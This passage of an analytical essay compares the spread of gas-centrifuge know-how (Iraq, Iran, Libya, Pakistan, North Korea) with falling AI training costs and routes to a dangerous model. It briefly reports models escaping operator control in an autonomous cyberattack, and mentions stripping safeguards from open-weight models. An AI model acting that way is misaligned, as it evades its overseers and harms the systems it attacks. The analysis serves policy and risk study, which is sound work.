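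Foreign governments tried to stop the program's growth for most of this period. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Glaser and colleagues, who include the former Iranian nuclear negotiator Hossein Mousavian, write that Iranian policymakers count the lives of some centrifuge experts among the program's losses, along with sanctions that had cost the country more than an estimated $100 billion. Over the same years, Iran doubled its number of IR-1s and took the IR-2m from small tests to six full cascades. The killings may have slowed particular projects, but they did not remove enough skill to stop the program from growing.

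### The strikes and the position at the end of 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that inspectors knew about except one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about that plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. By November 2026 they still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained any nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

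The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. The two sides reached a ceasefire on April 8. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that gave them until August 17 to settle the future of the nuclear program, but they missed the deadline. On December 5, Iran's foreign minister said talks were still possible if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

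Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much equipment is left. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into mountain tunnels in the autumn of 2025. The claim comes from Israeli intelligence, and Israel has an interest in showing that the danger is not over. Experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) think that Iran may still have enough 60 percent enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. Most of the work of enriching that uranium is already done, so Iran would need far fewer centrifuges for the remaining enrichment than it needed at the start.

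### Whether bombing can remove knowledge

People were arguing about this long before the strikes. In August 2008 Albright and two colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security published a report, *Can Military Strikes Destroy Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program? Probably Not*.

Iran had far fewer machines then. By 2014 it had built and installed about 19,000, so many people must have made parts, balanced rotors and replaced broken machines. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, but it isn't publicly clear how many of them worked on centrifuges. Assembling an IR-1 also takes a very different skill from the judgment of the fifty to seventy American bomb designers MacKenzie and Spinardi discussed. If hundreds of technicians have a skill, killing a dozen senior people will not remove it, although the killings might remove the ability to design a better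 machine or manage the whole effort.

Bombing can still be effective without erasing knowledge, because it destroys machine tools, test equipment and stocks of parts, leaving the people who know how to use them with nothing to practice on. Skill fades without practice, as the Iraq Survey Group thought had happened in Iraq after 1991. Further strikes can prolong the interruption, and the risk of being killed may discourage young engineers from joining. Ephraim Asculai, interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), thinks the strikes delayed the program significantly but left Iran with the resources to rebuild it.

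The suspension of 2003 to 2006 gives some idea of how quickly the skill might fade. Iran left its first large cascade shut down for more than two years and had it enriching uranium within about two months of resuming the tests. The eighteen months between the strikes of June 2025 and the end of 2026 are a shorter break. The comparison somewhat overstates how easily Iran could recover now, because in 2003 nobody had bombed its workshops, and because it did not fully observe the suspension, so some of its people probably stayed in practice. Still, the earlier break suggests that a year or two without running a plant does not send a program back to the beginning.

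In 2014, Glaser and colleagues estimated that Iran would need at least six months to assemble, balance and connect 1,000 advanced centrifuges from stored parts. This is a benchmark for a rebuild by people who still have the know-how. If Iran rebuilt in less than a year, the know-how had survived the strikes, but if it took several years despite having the parts and a safe place to work, that would be good evidence that the strikes had removed it.

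So far there has been no such test that outsiders can observe. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in September 2026 that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's program for over a year. If no new plant appears, it will be hard to tell whether Iran has forgotten how to build one, lacks the equipment, or expects someone to bomb it. I would guess the second or third, since the people who built the last plants were working only eighteen months ago.

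## Comparisons across some twenty national programs

People study Iraq, Libya and Iran because their programs alarmed other governments. A country that built a centrifuge with little difficulty and never wanted a bomb gets far less attention. These three troubled cases therefore can't show how hard centrifuges are to build in general.

In 2014 R. Scott Kemp, the physicist who blamed Jesse Beams's wartime failure on the design, compared the histories of twenty countries' centrifuge programs, drawing on formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help. In an MIT News interview, he put the number of programs at 21. His research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He thinks the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s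 and 1980s.

Summaries of his results differ slightly. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states built enrichment plants without outside help, and that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries got centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The two counts may measure different things, since a country can have foreign help and still use few people. Both are about two thirds of the total.

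In 2017 Kemp looked more closely at nine countries, including Australia, Brazil and Japan, that became able to make centrifuges although they are not known to have been seeking weapons at the time. He concluded that public information and basic technology were enough.

Later programs that succeeded "without outside help" could still start from Gernot Zippe's unclassified work in Virginia, which had put a workable approach into the open literature. If thirteen countries succeeded mainly from published material, a strong version of the tacit knowledge theory is wrong, at least for the simplest machines.

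But some of the early teams had more than documents to work from. Engineers from Union Carbide toured Zippe's laboratory in July 1960, and the research director of Britain's atomic energy authority got a briefing on his work. Harry Collins found that the builders of the TEA laser needed this kind of contact. Kemp also conducted his interviews decades after some of the events, and a retired director might not think to mention a brief but useful visit to another laboratory.

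### What small teams managed

Besides writing forecasts, Union Carbide took on a project for the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1960 to build fast centrifuges from the Soviet design and connect them in a cascade, partly to learn how easily other countries could do the same. According to Kemp's account in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), within 15 months a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component and had run a cascade at 80 percent efficiency.

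That is at most about 19 person-years of work. Iran's three researchers put in about 18 between 1987 and 1993 and had no reliable machine at the end. This is some of the better evidence that the amount of effort was not Iran's only problem. The Americans had excellent workshops and had seen a working machine, and their 15 people could cover many more trades than Iran's three. The Iranians had incomplete drawings. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered most, and the Iranian figure comes from Iran's own account.

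Australia is a better guide to what a small country could do. Its program, known as the Whistle Project, began in the 1960s with a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and had between three and six researchers for its first three years. Kemp counts it as a success, although Australia never built a production plant.

Brazil started with about ten people, according to a former science official, or fifteen to twenty, according to a member of the research staff. It had been running older German centrifuges since 1959. The Brazilians knew these were inferior to the newer type but wanted them for research and training, much as Iraq later used Beams's design. In September 1987 Brazil's president announced that the country had enriched uranium.

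It is less clear that Brazil did this alone. Its design appears very similar to the one that Bruno Stemmler, Karl Heinz Schaab and their colleagues shared with Iraq, and a trade journalist reported in 1993 that the two countries' programs had closer ties than previously thought. A researcher could reasonably count Brazil as a home-grown success or as an assisted one. With only twenty countries, a few decisions like this can noticeably change the result.

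Brazil's program also started small, but it eventually employed 100 to 150 people and had cost about $250 million by 2005. In a passage reproduced by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp estimates that a plant able to make material for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. He says a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could already build such a plant in the 1960s. Brazil's total doesn't contradict his estimate, because it includes decades of further development, but $20 million looks like the cost for a team that makes few mistakes.

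Japan had far more industry than Brazil and still had trouble. It chose a leader with related experience, an engineer who had built a centrifuge for purifying liquid chemicals. Kemp suggests that Japanese workplace culture slowed the research because junior engineers could not easily contradict their superiors. The same culture did very well at making cars and electronics, which he explains by saying that hierarchy suits organized production better than discovery. That's possible, but evidence from one country isn't enough to establish it. The Japanese began making centrifuges in numbers and connecting them in cascades only after they introduced computer modeling. The timing may be a coincidence, but if the modeling helped, some of what the Japanese had lacked was explicit knowledge.

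### About two years, give or take a lot

Kemp estimates that home-grown programs took two years on average to develop a subcritical machine, much less time than the usual stories about centrifuges suggest. But the average covers few programs, and they varied widely.

In the 2017 study he tested whether the average development time was longer than 15 months. The p-value was 0.37, which means roughly that if the true average were 15 months, a sample this small would look at least as slow as the real one more than a third of the time. The data are therefore consistent with an average of 15 months, and presumably also with one well over two years.

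He also estimated how earlier work on a Beams-type machine affected the time a country took to develop the Soviet type. On average it shortened development by 0.3 months, plus or minus 11.8 months, so it could have saved or added about a year. The estimate is too imprecise to support or contradict the Iraqi engineers' belief that their year with Beams's design had taught them to read the European drawings.

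Kemp warns that his estimate is not a prediction. He wanted to compare each country's development time with its level of industry and the priority it gave the work, but he had no staff or budget figures for most programs. Substitutes for those figures would probably have required more variables than he had countries, and a regression with that many variables can fit the data perfectly without explaining why development times differed.

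Such an average also leaves out programs that never finished. Suppose six programs build a machine in two years and four others give up after six years. The average development time is two years, which is accurate for the programs that succeeded but very misleading for a government deciding whether to start.

Still, it is useful to put the troubled programs next to the others. The milestones differ, so the comparison is rough:

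| Program | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide team | Start of project to a working cascade | 15 months |
| Simple home-grown machines | Development of the centrifuge, on average | About 2 years |
| Iraq | European drawings to first test with uranium gas | 23 months |
| Iran | Extra staff in 1997 to first test with uranium gas | About 2 years |
| Libya | Assembled machines to first successful test, without uranium | Up to 3 years 4 months |
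| Pakistan | Development of its copied centrifuge | About 6 years |

Iraq and Iran look fairly ordinary in this comparison. Both had advantages that the table leaves out. Iraq had practiced for a year and had German engineers, and Iran had been working slowly for a decade. But neither seems to have been unusually bad at getting one machine to run once it had a proper team and a usable design.

Libya does look bad, since somebody else had already assembled its machines. Kemp concedes this case, saying in the MIT interview that states must still know how to run a research program and that political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq. He expects them to limit a small subset of future programs too. His caution about Iraq seems right, since Iraq had a machine running in about the usual time and never had the chance to show whether it could complete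 the next stage.

### Whether the blueprints cost Pakistan time

Pakistan's result in the table is surprising. It had both A. Q. Khan, who had worked among Dutch engineers, and the plans he stole, yet it took about three times as long as countries that started with neither.

Montgomery attributes this to the choice of machine. Pakistan had been planning a simple subcritical centrifuge. Khan's plans made a supercritical one seem within reach, although it was much harder to make and Pakistan did not yet have the industry for it. When Pakistan switched to that design, it also had to change the rest of its enrichment plans.

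So the stolen blueprints may have added about four years to the work, though that estimate is probably too high. Kemp's two-year average includes countries with much stronger industries, and Pakistan might have needed three or four years for the simple machine as well. Each supercritical centrifuge also does more separation, so some of the extra time went into a machine that Pakistan would need fewer of. Pakistan is also only one country, and it could have been slow for other reasons, including the rivalry between its plutonium and enrichment programs, which Montgomery himself mentions.

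Montgomery extends the argument to Khan's customers. Iran and Libya bought the same difficult technology without the designers' tacit knowledge, and their organizations were poorly equipped to absorb it. Khan likewise said that both countries lacked the industry, skilled workers and expertise for it. His claim is plausible, but he had a motive to make it, because he was accused of helping them get the bomb.

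Montgomery also argues that the network's customers were easier to track because they used the same parts. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they followed the cargo of the *BBC China* from the factory. Knowledge of the shared design later helped the people who sabotaged Iran's plant. A purchase can therefore slow a program by exposing it, even if the buyer's engineers are excellent.

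Showing that the network slowed its customers down requires some idea of what they would have done without it. For Pakistan, there is at least a plan for a simpler machine. Libya had already failed for about a decade with a foreign expert on site, so it seems unlikely that Khan's goods held it back. Iran's three researchers might well have finished sooner if Iran had put them on a simple machine in 1987, though nobody can say by how much. Iran's later switch to a shorter, subcritical P-2 suggests that an easier design was within its reach.

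The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* takes the opposite view from Kemp's. It says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea concentrated on buying abroad because they could not have made centrifuges on their own. If so, the smugglers clearly helped them. But a government may buy what it could make itself if buying looks quicker, so the purchases alone don't prove that it lacked the ability.

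The political scientist Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) covers foreign assistance more widely. Montgomery cites it for the count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and as an example of the usual view that Khan's network sped up proliferation, but he argues that few of the transfers achieved much. Simply comparing countries that had help with countries that didn't could mislead either side. Montgomery points out that weak programs have more reason to look for help, which makes help look less effective than it is. Suppliers may also prefer customers who seem likely to succeed, which would make help look more effective than it is.

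Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, offers a way to reconcile them. He argues that foreign help can greatly speed up a well-managed program, while a badly managed one uses it poorly and may even go backwards. Suppose that help saves a well-managed program three years and delays a badly managed one by two. If two well-managed programs and three badly managed ones receive it, the average effect is zero, even though help changed how long each of the five took.

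### Good managers and scientists who come home

Hymans's own theory is about management, and it rests mainly on the drop in success from seven out of seven early weapons projects to three out of ten later ones. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the seventeen projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about 0.6 percent of the time. But this doesn't show what caused the drop, and the count covers projects to build a bomb by any route, a much broader category than Kemp's centrifuge programs.

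Hymans has a good argument against technical difficulty as the main explanation. If the technology were the main obstacle, later projects should have been quicker than early ones, because so much information had become public in between. Lack of money is also an unlikely cause, since the countries that failed had, on average, higher incomes per person when they started than those that succeeded.

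Hymans's favorite example of good management is China. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the bomb project, put expertise ahead of political loyalty and said that as a manager he served the experts. China tested a bomb three years before its original target date. In Iraq, by contrast, Hussein Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi in 1987 how long the first centrifuge would take. According to Hymans, Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was frightened, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. Obeidi's private estimate of two years matched Kemp's average.

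Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, thinks that Hymans's histories show that good management matters, but notes that Hymans's book aims for a more ambitious general theory of why projects are efficient. The book's four case studies are Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina. China is awkward for the theory because Mao's government showed little respect for professionals. Hymans calls it the exception that proves the rule, since Nie protected the scientists. This is reasonable if historians can show that Nie managed well using evidence other than the bomb's success. Otherwise, any success under a bad government could be credited to an unusually good manager.

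Kemp and Hymans both think that running a research program is harder than getting the technology, but they disagree about how many countries can run one. Kemp expects institutions to stop only a few, whereas Hymans thinks most developing countries will manage their projects badly. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the countries they chose. Many of Kemp's programs were small, and some belonged to countries that weren't seeking a bomb, so a dictator had little reason to interfere. Hymans chose projects that national leaders had clearly ordered.

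Some programs may also have done better because their own scientists had trained abroad, which Carrigan found was usual in successful nuclear states. Khan, for example, came home to Pakistan from the Netherlands with the plans and some idea of how the people who wrote them worked. Iran and Libya got related plans from him but had nobody of their own who had worked in a centrifuge factory, and both had more trouble. Pakistan also wanted the machines more urgently than Iran did in 1987, so training may not explain the whole difference.

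However, many unsuccessful states also trained people abroad. Iraq's senior centrifuge engineers had studied in Europe and the United States. From the early years of its program, Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to leading Western laboratories, but Hymans writes that thousands of scientists, engineers and other specialists later left the country for good. Some who stayed worked against Tito's plan for a bomb. These failures suggest that foreign training helps if the people return, want to do the job and have a decent organization to work in. Those conditions are easy to miss if one looks only at the successes.

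An inexperienced government that hires foreigners can't tell which of them are competent. In Argentina, Juan Perón trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, and announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, which he had not. Iraq was luckier with the Germans, but it could easily have ended up with somebody like Richter.

### North Korea

North Korea is an exception to nearly all explanations of why centrifuge programs fail. It is poor, isolated and extremely authoritarian, and it bought from the same network as Libya, yet it has successfully made centrifuges.

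According to Montgomery, North Korea chose better than the Khan network's other customers. It based its program on the P-2 and moved quickly to make the parts at home, which it could probably do by 2009. Khan supplied it with enrichment technology during the 1990s, so the work may have taken ten years or more, but outsiders don't know when North Korea began in earnest, how many people it used or how many machines it broke. The program is therefore of little use for measuring the know-how gap, but it is good evidence against the idea that buyers from the Khan network were bound to fail.

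Ordinary industrial skill may explain much of the difference. North Korea already built its own missiles, so it had machinists and engineers who were used to making demanding equipment without much foreign help. Libya lacked such workers, and Schaab thought Iraq was short of this kind of skill too.

Hymans pointed out in 2012 that North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had essentially fizzled and that the second hadn't worked properly either. North Korea has since carried out four more, and the last, in 2017, was by far the largest. This is consistent with Hymans's claim, which was that badly governed states usually take longer and fail more often, not that they can't build a bomb. But it weakens the case for relying on bad management as a defense, because a government that is willing to keep going can apparently succeed despite a lot of it.

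North Korea's first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium rather than uranium from its centrifuges, so Montgomery can count the country as a centrifuge success and still say that Khan did not speed up its first test. The centrifuges have probably helped it to build more bombs since then.

### What the American forecasters expected

Union Carbide's forecasters had none of these histories to go on in 1960. They revised their estimates in 1964 after the company's own engineers had run a cascade, and the National Security Archive has published both sets:

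| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industry, such as Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited industry, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it | About 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

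The second set of estimates is more pessimistic, even though 15 engineers had just built a small experimental cascade in only 15 months. The forecasters were estimating the time to build a secret plant that could make enough uranium for a weapon, and presumably they now had a better idea of how much work remained after building such a cascade.

The difference between the last two columns is an early guess at how much time technical information would save. Knowing something about the American work would save an advanced country three years and a less advanced one two. The forecasters thought the least industrial countries would need advisers as well as information. This view is close to what Michael Dennis would say about tacit knowledge, although the forecasters based it on only one small project.

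The 1964 study's time estimates hold up fairly well. It put Pakistan in the same group as Egypt and Peru, which would mean nine years with help. Khan returned in 1975, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had moved on from the P-1. Iran's serious work also took about as long as the study estimated, though a cascade of 164 machines is some way short of a weapons plant.

In 1960 an Atomic Energy Commission official thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. Kemp later found about twenty programs, so the official was not far off about ability. Such estimates were less accurate as warnings about how many countries would build a bomb. Pakistan is still the only country that has built its first bomb with uranium from centrifuges. Most of the others stopped once they knew they could make the material, or never wanted a weapon. Kemp thinks that security ties with the United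 States and the general condemnation of nuclear weapons were major reasons for this.

Later forecasts about Iran made a similar mistake. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, and the date later slipped to 2005, 2010 and 2015. In 2012 Hymans cited these missed dates to argue that Iran's own managers were the main obstacle to its program, which might take a very long time or fail. Iran still has no known bomb at the end of 2026, which seems to support his view. But it did learn to run thousands of centrifuges and enrich uranium to 60 percent, which he gave readers little reason to expect. Diplomacy, sabotage and bombing explain at least some of the remaining delay, and Iran may also have chosen to stop short of a bomb.

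### From a machine to a plant

Kemp's evidence is strongest on building a first working centrifuge and much weaker on running a plant for years, because many of the countries he studied never tried to build such a plant. Australia's few researchers did not have to replace hundreds of broken machines or train a night shift. They also did not have to hide, so they could buy equipment and ask questions more freely than Iraqis could.

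On the other hand, a plant for one bomb a year is far smaller than those Iran and Urenco built, and a government that wants only a few weapons can tolerate a lot of waste. Jenkins notes that Kemp still sees some use for export controls, since they force a country to make things itself and spend time on the problems that follow. They also make it harder to build high-performance machines, which matters more to a country that wants cheap reactor fuel than to one that wants a bomb regardless of expense.

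The United States best illustrates how much harder it is to build a commercial enrichment plant than a working centrifuge. Zippe's visit led to what Kemp calls the most advanced centrifuge research program in the world. Yet when Kemp wrote in 2017, more than fifty years after the Union Carbide team ran its cascade, the country had still not put its own centrifuges into commercial use. He attributes this partly to the money it had already spent on gaseous diffusion and partly to poor management decisions. A lack of skill may also have contributed, since in 2012 a plan to install over 11,000 centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, was in trouble for technical as well as financial reasons.

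## What falling costs do to a shortage of know-how, in theory and in AI

According to Kemp, the technical barrier to building a simple centrifuge took about two decades to disappear. AI is changing much faster. The computing power needed to match a given model falls several-fold every year, so a small company may soon be able to afford a failed attempt that only a rich one can afford today. That should make missing know-how less of an obstacle, but how much less depends on how someone acquires a dangerous system.

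A dangerous AI system here means a model that can seriously help people who want to cause mass harm, or one that can act harmfully beyond its operators' control. Models have already escaped their operators' control on a small scale. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI then revealed that its models had carried it out, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

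### Three routes to a dangerous model

A group could train such a model from scratch. It would collect data, write or borrow the code, and pay for training runs until one worked. Know-how matters most on this route. As with centrifuge blueprints, published papers describe roughly what to do, and the group has to do all of it itself.

A group could instead download an open-weight model and adapt it, for example by training it a little more on new material or by removing its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) covers this risk. The nearest nuclear equivalent is buying parts, as Iran did, but it is a poor one because an open-weight model works on the day it arrives, whereas Libya's centrifuge parts came without the rotors. The skill needed to adapt a model depends on the model. If it already has the dangerous ability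 and only its safeguards block it, the job may be small. If its developer kept the relevant material out of its training, the group has to train the model on that material, which is more like training a model from scratch.

The remaining route is to obtain the weights of a finished model that its developer meant to keep private. RAND, an American research organization, calls the weights a company's "crown jewels" because a thief who has them gets the product of all the company's spending on data, algorithms and computing. Obtaining them is like receiving finished centrifuges, as Libya did, though Libya then took years to get one running.

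The comparison with centrifuges fails badly for model weights, because they can be copied perfectly. Someone with a rotor drawing still has to make the rotor, and even a finished rotor is only one machine part that will eventually break. A thief with one set of weights can make a thousand identical copies in an afternoon, and none of them wears out. The thief still needs chips and people who can run a large model across many of them, but such people are not rare, since many companies run open-weight models for customers. However, a stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, and a thief who wants a better one needs the know-how to make it.

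People can also misuse a model through its developer's own service. In that case the developer keeps control and can add safeguards, as Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If it releases the weights, it can't take them back.

### A simple model of paying to learn

One way to think about missing know-how is as a number of failures that a developer has yet to go through. The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

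money = F + N·c

time = N·t

N is the number of failed attempts the developer needs before it knows enough to succeed. Each attempt costs c and takes time t. F is the fixed cost of everything else, such as staff and offices. Suppose N is 10, and each attempt costs $20 million and takes two months. The learning bill, N·c, is then $200 million, and the learning takes 20 months.

If the cost of an attempt falls tenfold, to $2 million, the total cost of learning drops to $20 million, but the developer still needs 20 months.

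Cheaper attempts therefore mostly change who can afford to learn. A developer with $40 million for experiments could pay for only two failures at the old price, far too few, but for twenty at the new one. A developer that could already afford all ten failures saves money but finishes no sooner.

The developer could try to finish sooner by running attempts side by side. This is wasteful because it can't apply what it learns from one attempt to the others running at the same time. Suppose it learns as much from five simultaneous attempts as from two in a row. It then needs five rounds, which take 10 months, but it pays for 25 attempts. That costs $500 million at the old price and $50 million at the new one. So lower costs can shorten the delay after all, by making the extra attempts affordable. Iraq's planners reasoned similarly when they designed a factory that would discard many of its centrifuges.

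This has limits. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) notes that some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any single chain of steps. The paper is about research by very large numbers of AI systems, but a beginner has the same problem if each failure hides the next one.

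The weakest assumption in the model is that t stays fixed. If better algorithms cut the computation in a run by nine tenths, a developer can keep all its chips and finish in a tenth of the time, or save money by renting a tenth as many chips and wait as long as before. A poor developer will usually have to rent fewer chips. Some of t isn't computation anyway, because people have to prepare the data, test the result and work out what went wrong.

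The research group Epoch AI estimates that the length of the leading companies' training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms.

The cost of an attempt also keeps falling while the developer learns. If it falls threefold a year, ten attempts made two months apart cost about $100 million in total, half of what they would cost at a constant price.

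### Evidence from company spending

AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs that produce their products. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took about 10 percent of the money at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that had published accounts before selling shares.

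Those nine dollars paid for failures, but also for basic research, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. A competitor that already knew what worked could presumably skip much of this, so Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

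Experienced developers still have failures. OpenAI began a model called Arrakis in late 2022, hoping to run its chatbot more cheaply. It had dropped the launch by mid-2023 because the model was less efficient than expected, according to The Information.

### What lowers the number of failures

Preventing a failure saves a developer both money and time. An expert who prevents six of the ten failures saves $120 million and 12 months at the old price of computing. At the new price, the expert saves $12 million and the same 12 months. As computing gets cheaper, experience saves less money but just as much time, so a developer in a hurry will still want it.

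Iraq's German engineers lowered N in this way, and AI companies hire from one another for much the same reason. Pilz and colleagues think advances in efficiency now spread mainly through employees who change companies.

Published code probably helps AI developers more than drawings helped centrifuge builders. A machinist with a rotor drawing still has to work out how to make the rotor, but a computer runs training code exactly as written, including details that nobody thought to explain. The code may still fail on different chips or data, and somebody then has to understand why. Tools that catch errors early make this easier. After training GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained the older GPT-4 with far fewer people, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

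AI advice might also lower N by warning a beginner about a mistake before they make it. Only controlled tests can show how much it helps.

PCR, the method of copying DNA that once depended on technicians with "golden hands", shows how far N can fall. Jordan and Lynch (1998) studied how PCR spread in the decade after its invention, in *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*. According to a summary of their research grant on Grantome, a database of grants, companies were already packaging PCR as an easy-to-use "black box" for hospitals, forensic laboratories and researchers when it was only a few years old. The companies had in effect gone through the failures for their customers. Much the same happened with the cyclotron's descendants, and a factory can now buy a particle accelerator, as Dennis notes.

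Paying customers helped make PCR easier to use, because they gave the company that owned it a strong reason to simplify it. That company had developed and patented PCR, and the first of the main patents lasted until March 2005, according to *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006). Secret centrifuges had no such market, and the Khan network, the closest thing to a supplier of ready-made plants, never delivered a complete one to Libya. AI looks more like PCR, because thousands of ordinary businesses want to train and adapt models. Companies therefore compete to make this easier, and someone with bad intentions can use the same tools.

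PCR is a hopeful or worrying precedent depending on the technology, but it is also a biased example, because people remember the techniques that became routine. Commercial centrifuges had paying customers for decades, yet the United States still struggled to build a plant full of them.

### How fast AI costs are falling

The cost of training a model with a given ability matters most to those who train from scratch, but everyone who has such a model, however they got it, is affected by the cost of running it.

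Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) collects the main estimates of how fast the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability is falling. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. A well-known earlier estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, gives about sixfold a year by its main method.

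The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, MIRI drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least computation so far. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

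These ranges are so wide because there are few models to compare and companies often keep their training computation secret. Extrapolating from a single comparison can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. A fivefold improvement every month would be a 244-million-fold improvement every year. Ho also admits that one of the earlier estimates assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. A critic argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of growth as much as nine times slower.

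The causes of the fall matter here as well, because they determine who benefits:

- Much of it may come from better training data, which companies have no need to share.
- Some comes from distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one's answers. An early example kept 97 percent of the original's ability for 3 percent of the computation. The saving is real, but it is available only to somebody who can use the stronger model, and the usual figures leave out what that model cost.
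- Some inventions help large runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6 times less computation than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger.

Costs would therefore probably fall more slowly for a small developer working alone than the headline figures suggest, though they might fall faster than that if the developer had access to a stronger model.

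Running costs are easier to measure because companies publish their prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate better technology from competition, they looked at open-weight models, which carry little markup because anyone can offer them. After allowing for cheaper chips, they estimated that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure for the science test, 3.2-fold, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 6.8.

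On the same science test, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Abilities seem to get cheaper fastest when they are new. But over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned more before answering.

### Wider access and a rising frontier

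Pilz and colleagues explain how a given level of AI performance can get cheaper even as the leading companies spend more. Each year, a dollar buys more computation, and the same amount of computation produces better performance. More people can therefore afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and any given budget buys a better model, which is the performance effect. Training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but the leading companies spent more than ever because they wanted better models.

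Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $500 million to train today and that the cost falls tenfold a year. A company that can spend $1 billion can already train it. One with $50 million can do so in a year, and a group with $500,000 can do so in three. The small group will then have the dangerous capability even though it has not caught up at all with the first company, whose $1 billion will buy training that would cost $1 trillion today.

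This might not matter to a business, since customers often prefer the best product. It matters a great deal for safety, because a model that can help kill many people remains dangerous even when a better one exists. The leader's advantage is useful mainly for defense. A company with a stronger model may be able to find and fix software flaws before attackers with a weaker model find them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that defense would work as well in biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for something a weaker one helped design. They emphasize the time between the leaders' discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to others, because governments can use it to prepare.

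Two things can break this pattern. In some fields performance reaches a limit, as it did when programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy, and everybody else catches up. And some dangerous models may never need a big budget. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

Their basic model leaves out know-how. It assumes that computation largely determines what a model can do, though they note that large runs also take skilled engineers. Adding the failures back in gives a rather surprising result. A developer that needs ten failures before its first success has to pay for eleven attempts instead of one. If its budget is fixed, it must wait until the cost of an attempt has fallen elevenfold further:

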